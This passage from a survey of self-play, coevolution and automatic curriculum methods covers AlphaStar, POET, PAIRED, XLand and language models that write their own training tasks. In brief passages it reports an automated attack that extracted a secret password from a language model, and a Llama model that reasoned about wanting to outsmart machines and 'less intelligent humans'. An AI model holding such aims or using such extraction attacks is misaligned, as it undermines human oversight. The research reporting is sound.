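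### The AlphaStar league

StarCraft II is harder for self-play. Players build armies in real time, see only part of the map, and choose between units that counter each other much as rock, paper and scissors do. Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind described their StarCraft program, AlphaStar, in 2019. It began by imitating human games, which already put it above 84% of ranked players, and then trained in a league with three kinds of agent:

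- Main agents try to beat everyone. They play 35% of their games against themselves and 50% against past members of the league. The rest are against exploiters and against old opponents they can no longer beat.
- Main exploiters play only against the main agents and look for their weaknesses.
- League exploiters look for strategies that beat the league as a whole.

When main agents play past members, they face the hardest ones most often. An opponent that the agent beats with probability $x$ gets a weight such as $(1-x)^2$, so one it beats half the time is 25 times as likely to appear as one it beats 90% of the time.

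The exploiters do not need to be good at StarCraft. A main exploiter that wins with only one trick is still useful, because a copy joins the league and the main agents must learn to stop the trick. The designers then reset the exploiter to the network that imitates people, so that it looks for a new weakness instead of getting better at exploiting the old one. The designers built this variety into the league, whereas Zaman and colleagues' parasites diversified because their hosts did.

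After 44 days the league contained almost 900 players, and the main agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the official server. Vinyals and colleagues also tested parts of the design in shorter runs on one map. Adding exploiters made the main agents stronger and the league harder to exploit. Agents trained by plain self-play were rated almost as high as those that also trained against past opponents, but were much more likely to lose to some earlier version. A rating averages over opponents, so it can hide this kind of forgetting.

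### Hide-and-seek

Board games and StarCraft have fixed goals that people already know how to pursue. In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used self-play to find out whether competition alone could lead agents to use tools. They put two teams in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders scored 1 at each moment when all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and seekers scored the reverse. Nothing in the reward mentioned the objects. The strategies appeared in this order:

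1. Seekers chased hiders, who ran away.
2. Hiders used the time before the seekers could move to block the doors with boxes.
3. Seekers pushed ramps against the walls and climbed over.
4. Hiders took the ramps into their shelter or locked them in place.
5. Seekers climbed onto a box and rode it to the shelter. The simulator let an agent push itself along while standing on something, which nobody had planned.
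6. Hiders locked every box and ramp before building.

With the standard settings, the agents took 132 million games, or 34 hours, to reach the fourth stage. Each new strategy changed what the other side had to learn, much as faster foxes lead to the evolution of faster hares, though the agents changed what they did and not just how fast they did it. New strategies mostly replaced old ones, so few existed at the same time, and they stopped appearing once there was nothing left to lock.

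Baker and colleagues then tested whether what the agents had learned in hide-and-seek would help them elsewhere, by training them on five new tasks, such as remembering where objects were or building a shelter. They compared them with agents that started from scratch and with agents that had practised by seeking out unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents learned faster and scored higher than both groups on three of the five tasks, but the gains were small, so agents that learned to barricade doors with boxes may not have learned about boxes in a form they could easily reuse.

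### Driving without human examples

Until recently, most successes of self-play were in games. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy in a simulator called Gigaflow, where every other road user ran the same policy. One computer with eight graphics processors could simulate 42 years of driving per hour, and training covered 1.6 billion kilometres.

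Although the policy never saw human driving during training, it outperformed earlier systems in scenarios recorded from real traffic. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, as Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report. This may be partly because the copies it trained with did not all behave alike. According to *SHRED* (2026), Gigaflow feeds the network extra inputs that alter its behaviour, so a single network can play many kinds of driver. The designers chose these differences, as they would choose the features of a MAP-Elites grid.

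*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to follow Gigaflow's broad approach with another simulator, PufferDrive, in preparation for driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. The extra inputs produced the intended range of behaviour, but the models did not perform as well as Gigaflow.

Newer work tries to make the simulated traffic more realistic. Gigaflow's cars, cyclists and pedestrians all move according to the same physics, whereas *SHRED* gives each type its own movement, goals and rewards. Earlier policies received a ready-made list of nearby objects, but *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains on images instead.

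### Self-play with language models

Gradient training changes a policy in small steps, so self-play can get stuck at a local optimum. In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025), a language model writes each policy as a program, so the search can jump from one kind of strategy to another. The model receives two competing programs and the result of their contest, then writes a new version of one of them.

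The method has three versions. The plain one keeps a single program per side and tries to improve it. The second looks only for novelty. The third, quality-diversity self-play, turns each new program into an embedding of 64 numbers and finds the most similar programs in the archive. If the language model judges the new program to be truly different, it joins the archive. Otherwise, it must beat its nearest neighbour to replace it. This is MAP-Elites without features chosen in advance, though the language model now decides what counts as different.

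In Car Tag, where a pursuer chases an evader, the programs ranged from simple rules to tree search and reinforcement learning. The plain and quality-diversity versions both produced policies that beat strong human designs. In another test, an attacking program tried to extract a secret password from a language model. It got past six levels of defence, and the same method could then patch the weaknesses it had found. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) applies the same idea to PSRO by having a language model write the responses that a neural network would otherwise have to learn.

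SPIRAL (2025) tests whether playing games can improve a language model's general reasoning. The model plays noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game against continually updated versions of itself. Because one side in a game may have an advantage, SPIRAL compares each result with the average for that side. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning.

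Poker alone raised the scores of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by 8.6% in mathematics and by 8.4% on tests of general reasoning, a bigger gain than it got from imitating 25,000 games by expert players. Training on all three games improved four models by up to 10% across eight reasoning tests, according to the abstract quoted in Amplify Partners' *self play and autocurricula in the age of agents*. A model that has only been pretrained can gain from almost any reinforcement learning, if only because it learns to finish its answers properly. A model already trained on reasoning problems also improved, which is better evidence that playing the games improves reasoning. Three small games cannot supply an endless curriculum, so *GameSmith* (2026) proposes generating new zero-sum games.

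### Superhuman programs with simple weaknesses

Go suits self-play about as well as any game can, yet Go programs trained this way have weaknesses that an amateur would notice. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained attackers against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learned by self-play. Training the attackers took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and they won more than 97% of games against it when it used enough search to be superhuman.

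The attackers are bad at Go and lose to amateurs. Their main trick is to get KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surround the ring. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Human experts can use the same trick to consistently beat several different programs. So amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. This cycle extends to a level of play where the spinning top model predicts few cycles. The likely reason is that KataGo plays far from perfectly in these positions, because they almost never came up in self-play.

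*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already tried one of them, starting a small share of training games from positions typical of the attack. The improved program never lost to the original attacker. But after further training that used 8% as much computing power as the defence, that attacker won 92% of games with a slight variation on its original attack. A later attacker won 56% of games against a version from May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions before each move. Another found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

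The second defence was an arms race. For nine rounds, the team trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. The final version could beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the final version's computing power, beat it with another kind of ring. The new attacker won 81% of games when KataGo had a moderate amount of search. People handle these variations equally easily, so KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular rings rather than the general idea.

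For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer and trained it to professional level, but it had the same weakness. This ruled out the type of network as the cause, so they suspect self-play, because a player that only meets an equal with the same blind spots has little incentive to explore positions that neither understands.

The defences helped somewhat, as the final program from the arms race was harder to attack when it searched more. But nine rounds with one attacker at a time covered only a small part of the possible attacks. AlphaStar's league trained several exploiters at once, and a similar population might do better in Go, though Tseng and colleagues did not test one. The attackers could also practise against an opponent that had stopped adapting, an advantage parasites rarely have for long.

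### Beyond zero-sum games

When players can gain by cooperating, equilibria are no longer interchangeable. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and each of these is an equilibrium. A policy trained by self-play may settle on the left and pass its copies safely, then crash into a car that keeps right. More self-play will not reveal the problem, because the copies all follow the same convention.

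Self-play can also settle on an equilibrium that is worse for every player than another equilibrium of the same game. In an example with invented numbers, two hunters each get 4 if they hunt a stag together, but a hunter who tries this alone gets 0. A hunter who hunts hares always gets 3. If the partner hunts the stag with probability $q$, hunting the stag gives $4q$ on average, which is more than 3 only when $q$ is above 0.75. If two copies of an agent start by choosing at random, $q$ is 0.5, so both learn to hunt hares. They keep hunting hares even though both would get more by hunting the stag together.

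Lanctot and colleagues measured how much agents rely on the partners they trained with. They trained several pairs separately, then swapped the partners and compared the scores. Agents scored lower with partners they hadn't trained with, and the drop was larger when each agent could see less of its surroundings. This is a reason to train agents with a varied population even when they aren't competing.

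In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Noam Brown, who built some of the first superhuman poker programs and now works at OpenAI, argues that self-play suits two-player zero-sum games such as Go. In these games, the strategy that never loses on average is both what designers want and what self-play finds. This is his objection to the idea, which many people hold, that language models will follow AlphaGo, with self-play as the last step to superintelligence. Even in poker, this strategy wins less from weak players than a human expert would. It did not work well in the negotiation game Diplomacy, where Brown's team had to model the other players and adapt to them. Brown compares failing to adapt to speaking English at a table where everyone else speaks French.

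Brown says that in mathematics, one model could set problems for another and win whenever the other fails, but the first model might then set only 30-digit multiplications. Models that write their own problems therefore need a different reward.

Brown claims only that self-play gets harder outside zero-sum games, not that it always fails, and the results are mixed. Language models that practised a negotiation game against copies of themselves raised their scores with those copies 14- to 17-fold. With human partners and opponents, they scored 2.5 to 6 times as much as models that had not practised. This smaller gain started from very low scores, but the models had clearly learned more than conventions that only their copies understood. Pretraining on human text probably helped, because both copies already shared many human conventions.

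Driving is not zero-sum either, since nobody gains from a crash. Gigaflow's policy coped well with recorded human traffic, but recorded drivers do not react to what the policy does. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only for reward may behave unpredictably around people and fail to coordinate with them safely, so it adds a reward for resembling a model of human drivers. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with only a little human data. A small sample may be enough to show which side of the road people use, and self-play supplies the billions of kilometres of practice.

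## Environments that change with the agent

In self-play, the opponent gets harder to beat but the game stays the same, so the hide-and-seek agents eventually ran out of new strategies. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) argue in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* that the environment must change too, because competition at one fixed task will never produce a program that can write poetry and invent mathematics.

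### Mazes and their solvers

In 2017 Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley introduced minimal criterion coevolution, which evolves a population of mazes alongside a population of neural networks that navigate them. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. As in Chromaria, meeting the standard is enough. A maze gets no advantage when networks fail to solve it, so the two populations are more like orchids and the moths that pollinate them than like hares and foxes. In a single run, the mazes became more complex and more varied, and the networks continued to solve them.

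Wang and colleagues describe two drawbacks. A network that has solved a maze is under no pressure to solve it better. A maze slightly too hard for every current network is discarded immediately, even if one of them could have learned to solve it with a little training. Complexity can therefore rise only by drift, as in Gould's drunkard's walk.

### POET

POET adds training to this scheme. Its agents are simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground. A walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points. A short list of numbers describes each course, so mutating those numbers can widen the gaps or raise the stumps.

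POET starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, then repeats three steps:

1. Mutate courses whose walkers score at least 200. Keep a new course only if a current walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, and give priority to the courses least like earlier ones. When there are too many, remove the oldest.
2. Train each walker on its own course.
3. At intervals, try the walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, replace the resident with a copy of the visitor.

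Suppose a walker scores 20 on one new course, 150 on a second and 310 on a third. POET keeps only the second. Brant and Stanley's method would have deleted that course because the walker has not solved it, but a score of 150 suggests that the walker could learn to solve it with training.

The third step lets training on one course lead to a better solution on another. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along without fully standing up. A copy moved to a new course with small stumps, where it stumbled until it learned to stand and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course. After equal amounts of training there, the upright walker scored 349 and the crouching one 309. In three runs, about half of all attempts to replace a course's current walker succeeded. When the researchers turned transfers off, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest category.

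To test whether POET's route to a solution mattered, the researchers trained new walkers directly on three courses that POET had created and solved, using the same training algorithm. The best scores from five attempts per course were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These walkers had learned to stop before the first serious obstacle, which avoids the penalty for falling. The researchers also tried a simple curriculum that started on flat ground and gradually made the obstacles harder until they matched the target course, using as much computation as POET had. This often worked for the easiest of the three categories of course, but not for the harder two.

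The comparison favours POET in one respect, because the other methods were tested on courses that POET had happened to reach. Wang and colleagues accept that POET cannot guarantee a solution to a problem that someone else chooses. Still, the result shows that an algorithm can fail at a task when it trains from scratch but succeed after training on other tasks in an order nobody planned.

### Counting what POET creates and solves

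The original POET could only vary the numbers on its list. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list with a small neural network that can draw a landscape of any shape. It could then no longer judge novelty by comparing gap widths, so it ranks all the walkers by their scores on a course and treats the course as new if the ranking is unusual. For example, a walker that holds one leg in the air wastes energy on flat ground and ranks last there, but may rank first on a course with high stumps.

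One measure of progress is the number of novel environments that a system has created and solved so far. For walkers trained on obstacle courses, a course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers from the whole run, including archived ones, and if some walker later solves it. Repeating old challenges or building impossible ones therefore doesn't raise the count. Suppose a system creates ten courses, of which archived walkers can already cross two easily and no walker ever solves three others. If the remaining five meet both conditions, the count rises by five.

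The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. Enhanced POET's count was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000, though slightly more slowly after 30,000 because walkers needed longer to master the harder courses. Wang and colleagues attribute the original's plateau to its limited list of obstacles. They are probably right, but Enhanced POET changed the algorithm as well as the landscapes, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. They also expect Enhanced POET to level off eventually, because a two-legged walker can physically cross only so many kinds of ground. In Taylor's terms, most of the new courses are exploratory novelties, and all of them require only walking.

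### Regret

POET relies on hand-chosen limits of 50 and 300 points, which suit one walking task. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) looked for a rule that would find the right difficulty automatically. In unsupervised environment design, people specify what can vary, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and a program chooses the settings. Each combination of settings is called a level.

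If the program places walls at random, they rarely form anything like a maze. If it instead designs levels to make the learner fail, the easiest way is to wall off the goal. This leads to disengagement because the learner fails whatever it does.

Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, adds a second agent, the helper, which is on the level designer's side. The designer's reward is the learner's regret, the amount by which the helper outperforms it:

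$$\text{regret} = U(\text{helper}) - U(\text{learner}),$$

where $U$ is an agent's average reward on the level. Here are three levels, with success rates as rewards:

| Level | Helper | Learner | Designer's reward under pure opposition | Designer's reward under regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Useful | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |

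Under pure opposition, the designer's reward is the negative of the learner's success, so the impossible level gives the highest reward. With regret, the designer gets no reward for an impossible level because the helper fails there too. The useful level gives the highest reward because the helper can solve it and the learner has not mastered it. If agents also get more reward for finishing quickly, the helper scores higher on easier levels, which pushes the designer towards the easiest level that the learner still fails.

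Dennis and colleagues trained agents on small mazes and tested them on mazes that people had designed. PAIRED's agents solved one difficult maze in 40% of trials and another in 18%. Agents trained by pure opposition solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and those trained on random levels failed every time. In theory, if the designer, helper and learner reach an equilibrium, the learner will succeed wherever success is possible, provided that a single policy can do this and that success always brings a clearly higher reward than failure. But training may never reach an equilibrium.

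The regret estimate can be wrong because true regret compares the learner with the best possible policy, and the helper is only another agent in training. If both the learner and the helper fail on a hard but solvable level, it looks the same as an impossible one. One alternative is to train a separate policy to solve each level, but *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this takes a lot of computation, so a fixed amount covers fewer levels.

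### ACCEL

ACCEL, introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), combines regret with POET's mutations. It starts with simple levels such as empty rooms, keeps those with high regret in an archive, and makes small random edits to them. It estimates regret without a helper, from how far the learner's results exceed the learner's own predictions.

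ACCEL's learner solved 53% of mazes much larger than any it had trained on, compared with 25% for the next best method, which kept high-regret levels but did not edit them. On walking courses in POET's hardest category, it solved 12%, compared with 1% and 2% for two other methods. The share of such courses in ACCEL's archive kept rising during training. ACCEL used less than 0.5% as many simulation steps as POET, partly because it trains a single walker on all courses, while POET trains a specialist for each. But walkers trained with ACCEL rarely succeeded on six very hard courses modelled on ones that POET's specialists had solved.

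### Problems with regret

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) later found, in *No Regrets*, that the usual estimates do not measure regret very well. They collected 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved. One common estimate tended to be slightly higher on levels the agent solved more often. The other, which ACCEL uses, gave high scores to many levels the agent had already mastered. Agents trained this way therefore spend much of their time on levels that can teach them little. Regret itself worked well in settings simple enough for it to be calculated exactly.

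Rutherford and colleagues propose choosing levels by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the learner's success rate. The same quantity determines the training signal when an agent makes several attempts at a task. It is 0 for the impossible and trivial levels in the table and $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$ for the useful one. Choosing levels this way beat ACCEL and other methods in four domains, but measuring each success rate takes extra trial runs.

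The most instructive levels may also be rare among randomly generated ones. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both, and only a few place the door across the only route. Methods that pick from random levels did worse as the mazes grew. Mead and colleagues did better by training a designer that builds each maze as the agent explores it. They trained it with an estimate of regret that gives more weight to levels where things go worse than expected.

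Training an agent on the levels where its regret is highest can stop it from learning, even if regret is measured perfectly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a T-shaped maze in which the goal is on the left or the right and the agent cannot see which. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong side. The best the agent can do is guess, which gives an average reward of 0, so its regret is always 1. In ordinary mazes the reward is at most 0.9, so regret can't exceed 0.9. A designer that maximises regret will therefore keep choosing T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, over mazes where it could still improve. Choosing levels by $p(1-p)$ would not help, since the agent guesses right in half of the T-mazes, which gives them the highest possible score. Beukman and colleagues' solution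 is to fix the agent's behaviour on the highest-regret levels, then repeat the process on the rest. Their agents kept learning after ordinary regret-based training had stalled.

### XLand and AdA

Mazes and obstacle courses each require one kind of skill. DeepMind's XLand varies the goal as well as the landscape. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines an XLand task as a 3D world, a goal for each player and the policies of the other players. Goals combine simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. Hide-and-seek needs only one relation, which is whether one player can see the other.

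The software kept changing the training tasks to suit the agents' current abilities, and each generation of agents learned partly by imitating the one before. Training on a fixed range of tasks did not work as well. Stooke and colleagues then tested the final agent on new tasks, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. It earned some reward on every test task that people could solve. The range is impressive, but earning some reward is a low bar, because an agent scores whenever its goal is satisfied, even for a moment.

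XLand's successor adds hidden rules. For example, a yellow sphere that touches a black cube might turn both into a purple cube, and the agent may have to discover this by experiment. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, describes AdA, an agent trained on tasks from a space of more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. The team discarded tasks that were too easy or too hard and kept an archive of those with high estimated regret. AdA gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones. On new hand-written tasks, it worked out the rules and improved within minutes without any change to its weights, about as fast as trained human players.

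AdA's new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, when it could have seen only a tiny fraction of XLand's $10^{40}$ tasks. The number of tasks is a poor guide to how much there is to learn from them. XLand's tasks all combine the same few shapes, colours and relations, so an agent that has learned to experiment with these objects may find little new in the remaining tasks. The levelling off could also reflect the limits of the network or the training method. Adding new kinds of object or relation late in training would help to tell these explanations apart.

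### Environments written as code

A language model can write environments as programs, so they are no longer limited to a fixed list of settings. But most possible programs would be pointless to learn from, and regret does not exclude pointless tasks if they are hard. *OMNI* (2023) therefore uses a language model to judge which of the tasks an agent could learn next are interesting. This worked better than choosing tasks at random or only by how fast the agent was improving. Its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), also has the model write the code for new environments. It can in principle create any task that a computer can simulate, but in practice its range depends on what the model can program correctly and judges interesting.

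*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, March 2026) uses a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to write both the environments and the agents' policies as Python programs. The domains are mazes with keys and locked doors, a flat arena full of obstacles, and simulated city driving. In each round, the model writes several policies for the latest environment and the system keeps the best. It then tests every policy so far on every environment so far, and calculates the mixture of policies with the best worst-case result (a Nash mixture, as in PSRO). The model then writes several harder variants of the environment, and the system keeps the one where this mixture does worst.

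That last step is purely adversarial, so on its own it would favour impossible environments. COvolve avoids them with hand-written checks for each domain, such as one that ensures a maze has a solution.

The environments became harder. Mazes grew from empty rooms into dense layouts with several locked doors, and city streets filled with reckless drivers. When the model tried to write a policy for the hardest environment in each domain without seeing the easier ones, it failed every time, much like the walkers trained directly on POET's courses. The latest policy also tended to lose the ability to handle earlier environments, and the mixture prevented this.

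Results on standard tests from outside the system were less clear:

| Test | Latest policy only | Equal mixture of all policies | COvolve's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-room maze | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Key and door maze | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Locked-room maze | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Driving in a new town | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The latest policy alone was already perfect on the three mazes, which were much simpler than the ones COvolve had evolved, so the mixture could not do better there. Only the driving test left room for an advantage, and a difference of 0.09 across two runs is weak evidence of one.

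Sygkounas and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1, an older and weaker model, which produced simpler environments and weaker policies. The method was the same, so the language model's ability helps set the level that coevolution reaches. The runs were too short to show where GPT-5.2 would have levelled off. The hand-written checks cover only one domain at a time, which limited variety because a maze could never turn into a driving task.

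### Generated worlds

Other systems use no environment code. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes environments built from explicit rules, such as programs, from those in which a neural network predicts what the agent will observe after each action. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, is the second kind. It turns a written description into a 3D world that a user can explore in real time, and keeps that world consistent for a few minutes. In November 2025, the company announced SIMA 2, an agent that uses its Gemini language model to follow instructions in video games. The company also tested SIMA 2 in worlds made by Genie 3.

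A generator like this can change the scenery far more freely than POET or XLand can. But training also requires dependable consequences for the agent's actions and a way to tell whether it has succeeded. A program can check exactly whether a door is locked, but a neural network may let the agent walk through a locked door. The agent may learn to exploit that mistake, as the hide-and-seek agents exploited their simulator by riding on boxes. Agents also can't train on longer tasks if the world stays consistent for only a few minutes.

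Researchers rarely measure whether generated worlds keep getting harder and more varied as agents improve. Li and colleagues found established ways to check that an environment works correctly, but much less research on how to assess its diversity, complexity or realism. A count like Enhanced POET's would be a reasonable start, because it would show whether a generator is still producing worlds that no earlier agent could handle but some later agent can.

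## Language models that make their own training tasks

In several systems, a proposer writes problems and a solver attempts each one several times. A checker scores the answers, and reinforcement learning updates both the proposer and the solver, which can be two copies of a language model or a single model that switches between roles. The proposer is rewarded for problems that the solver solves only some of the time. This avoids a problem that worried Noam Brown about self-play in mathematics, which was that a model rewarded for defeating another would set only 30-digit multiplications.

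### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used a single model for both roles and Python as the checker. Each task consists of a program, an input and the output that the program returns. The solver sees part of the task and supplies the rest:

- In deduction, it sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce it.
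- In induction, it sees some pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program that fits them. Python tests the program on further pairs.

If the program squares a number, the model might get the input 3 in a deduction task and have to find the output. In an abduction task, it might get the output 9 and have to find an input, and either 3 or −3 would be correct.

Training starts from one program, which returns its input unchanged. The model first writes a stock of simple tasks, and then repeats four steps:

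1. The model reads some of its earlier tasks and writes a different one.
2. Python runs the new program. It rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs in two runs. Otherwise, it records the output as the correct answer.
3. The model tries to solve the task, and Python checks its answers.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model for its work in both roles.

If the solver succeeds in a share $s$ of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

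$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1,\\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The reward is 0 for both impossible tasks ($s = 0$) and trivial ones ($s = 1$), and it is highest for tasks that are only just solvable. A task solved half the time earns $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and one solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, although the solver gets a stronger training signal from tasks it solves half the time.

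Among models with 7 billion parameters, the best result came from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, which already specialised in code. Training raised its average on coding tests from 56.6% to 61.6%, and on mathematics tests from 23.9% to 39.1%, even though every training task was about code. Its overall score of 50.4% was 1.8 points above that of the best similar model trained on problems that people had collected. The choice of starting model explains that lead, because Absolute Zero reached 46.8% when it started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B, while another model that started from the same version and trained on 57,000 collected problems reached 48.6%.

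Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the system, using the general version:

| Version | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.0% | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6% | 32.0% | 43.3% |
| No induction tasks | 54.2% | 33.3% | 43.8% |
| Proposer does not see earlier tasks | 54.4% | 33.1% | 43.8% |
| Proposer receives no training | 54.8% | 36.0% | 45.4% |
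| Full system | 55.2% | 38.4% | 46.8% |

Training the proposer accounted for only 1.4 of the 7 points gained. Showing it earlier tasks, so that it could write different ones, mattered more. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on rewarding the proposer for tasks of the right difficulty. However, the untrained proposer shared its weights with the improving solver, so its tasks may also have changed.

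A Llama model trained on tasks it made itself once wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues concluded that such training still needs oversight, even if people don't have to write the tasks.

### Majority vote in place of a checker

Python can't check the answer to most mathematical questions written in ordinary language. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used a vote instead. Two copies of a model become the Challenger, which writes questions, and the Solver, which answers each question ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, meaning the answer that training treats as correct. If a share $\hat p$ of the answers agree with the label, the Challenger earns

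$$1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right|,$$

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. The Solver trains only on questions where between three and seven of its ten answers agreed.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, but the Solver answers 15 five times, 12 three times and something else twice. The label is then 15. The Challenger gets the full reward, and training makes the Solver more likely to give the wrong answer.

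Three rounds of R-Zero raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6% to about 49.1%. But the accuracy of the training labels, measured against GPT-4o's answers, fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third. A separate check with Google's Gemini gave 71%, 56%, 49% and 42% over four rounds. The labels got worse partly because the questions got harder. The Solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly, but only 47% of the third round's.

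Using one model for both roles made this worse. Label accuracy, measured with Gemini, was 63% in the first round, and performance declined after that round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Absolute Zero can use a single model because it gets its answers by running Python code.

### A population of models

Absolute Zero and R-Zero each train one solver. Sakana AI's AC/DC evolves a population of language models alongside a population of tasks, so it directly tests whether coevolving tasks can produce varied models. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) began with versions of the same base model specialised for general use, code and mathematics.

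AC/DC creates new models by merging existing ones, which takes far less computation than training. If a weight is 1.0 in the base model, 1.4 in the code model and 0.8 in the mathematics model, the differences from the base are +0.4 and −0.2. An equal merge adds their average, 0.1, to the base weight, giving 1.1. AC/DC then mutates the merged model by making small random changes to its weights.

A larger language model, the "scientist", writes the tasks, each with an answer and a scoring program. It makes a task harder if most models in the population solve it, makes it easier if few do, or writes a new variant. Another model rejects tasks that are too similar to earlier ones. The scientist also tries to solve each task, and the system drops tasks that no model in the population can solve.

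The archive describes each model by a list of 1s and 0s showing which tasks it solved, rather than by features chosen in advance. The best model always stays. Each of the others scores higher the more its list differs from those of the most similar models that did better. Suppose model A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, B solves 1 and 2, and C solves only task 4. B differs from A on one task, while C differs from A on four and from B on three, so C outranks B despite solving fewer tasks. At the end, the system picks the three or eight models that together solve the most tasks.

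Dai and colleagues tested these groups on standard benchmarks that had played no part in their evolution. They measured coverage, the share of questions that at least one model in the group answers correctly. They also tried methods for picking a single answer from each group, since a user usually needs one. The table shows the group's lead in percentage points, averaged over four families of base model:

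| Compared with | Coverage, 3 models | Coverage, 8 models | Single answer, 3 models | Single answer, 8 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hand-picked specialists | +3.99 | | +1.34 | |
| One general model, sampled 3 or 8 times | +2.45 | +2.04 | +0.99 | +1.05 |
| One much larger model | +2.68 | +10.19 | −3.89 | −0.25 |
| GPT-4o | −4.52 | +2.99 | −10.82 | −7.17 |

The large leads in coverage come from comparing eight attempts by the group with one by the general model. When the general model also had eight attempts, the group's lead shrank to 2 points, mostly because of a 7-point lead in the DeepSeek family. In the three Qwen families, the lead was −1.0, 0.6 and 1.5 points. Some of the advantage may also come from shorter answers. AC/DC limited answers to 512 tokens (pieces of words) as the models evolved, and the tests cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, a limit that many of the other models'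 answers exceeded.

There is better evidence that the changing tasks helped. With eight models, coverage was 3.62 points higher when the tasks changed than when the models evolved on a fixed set of synthetic tasks. The models also specialised, and one could answer chemistry questions that none of the others could. Three expert reviewers judged 98% of a sample of the tasks correct and 69% unlike standard benchmarks.

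Coevolving tasks therefore made the population slightly more varied. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the models mostly recombine skills from the starting models rather than acquire new knowledge. The scientist doesn't evolve, so its abilities limit the tasks.

### Tasks for agents that use tools

Tasks for agents that use software can be much longer than a mathematics question, and a program can still check the result. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that turn an agent's failed attempts into new tasks, explore unfamiliar software to find out what an agent could do with it, or write repair jobs for existing code.

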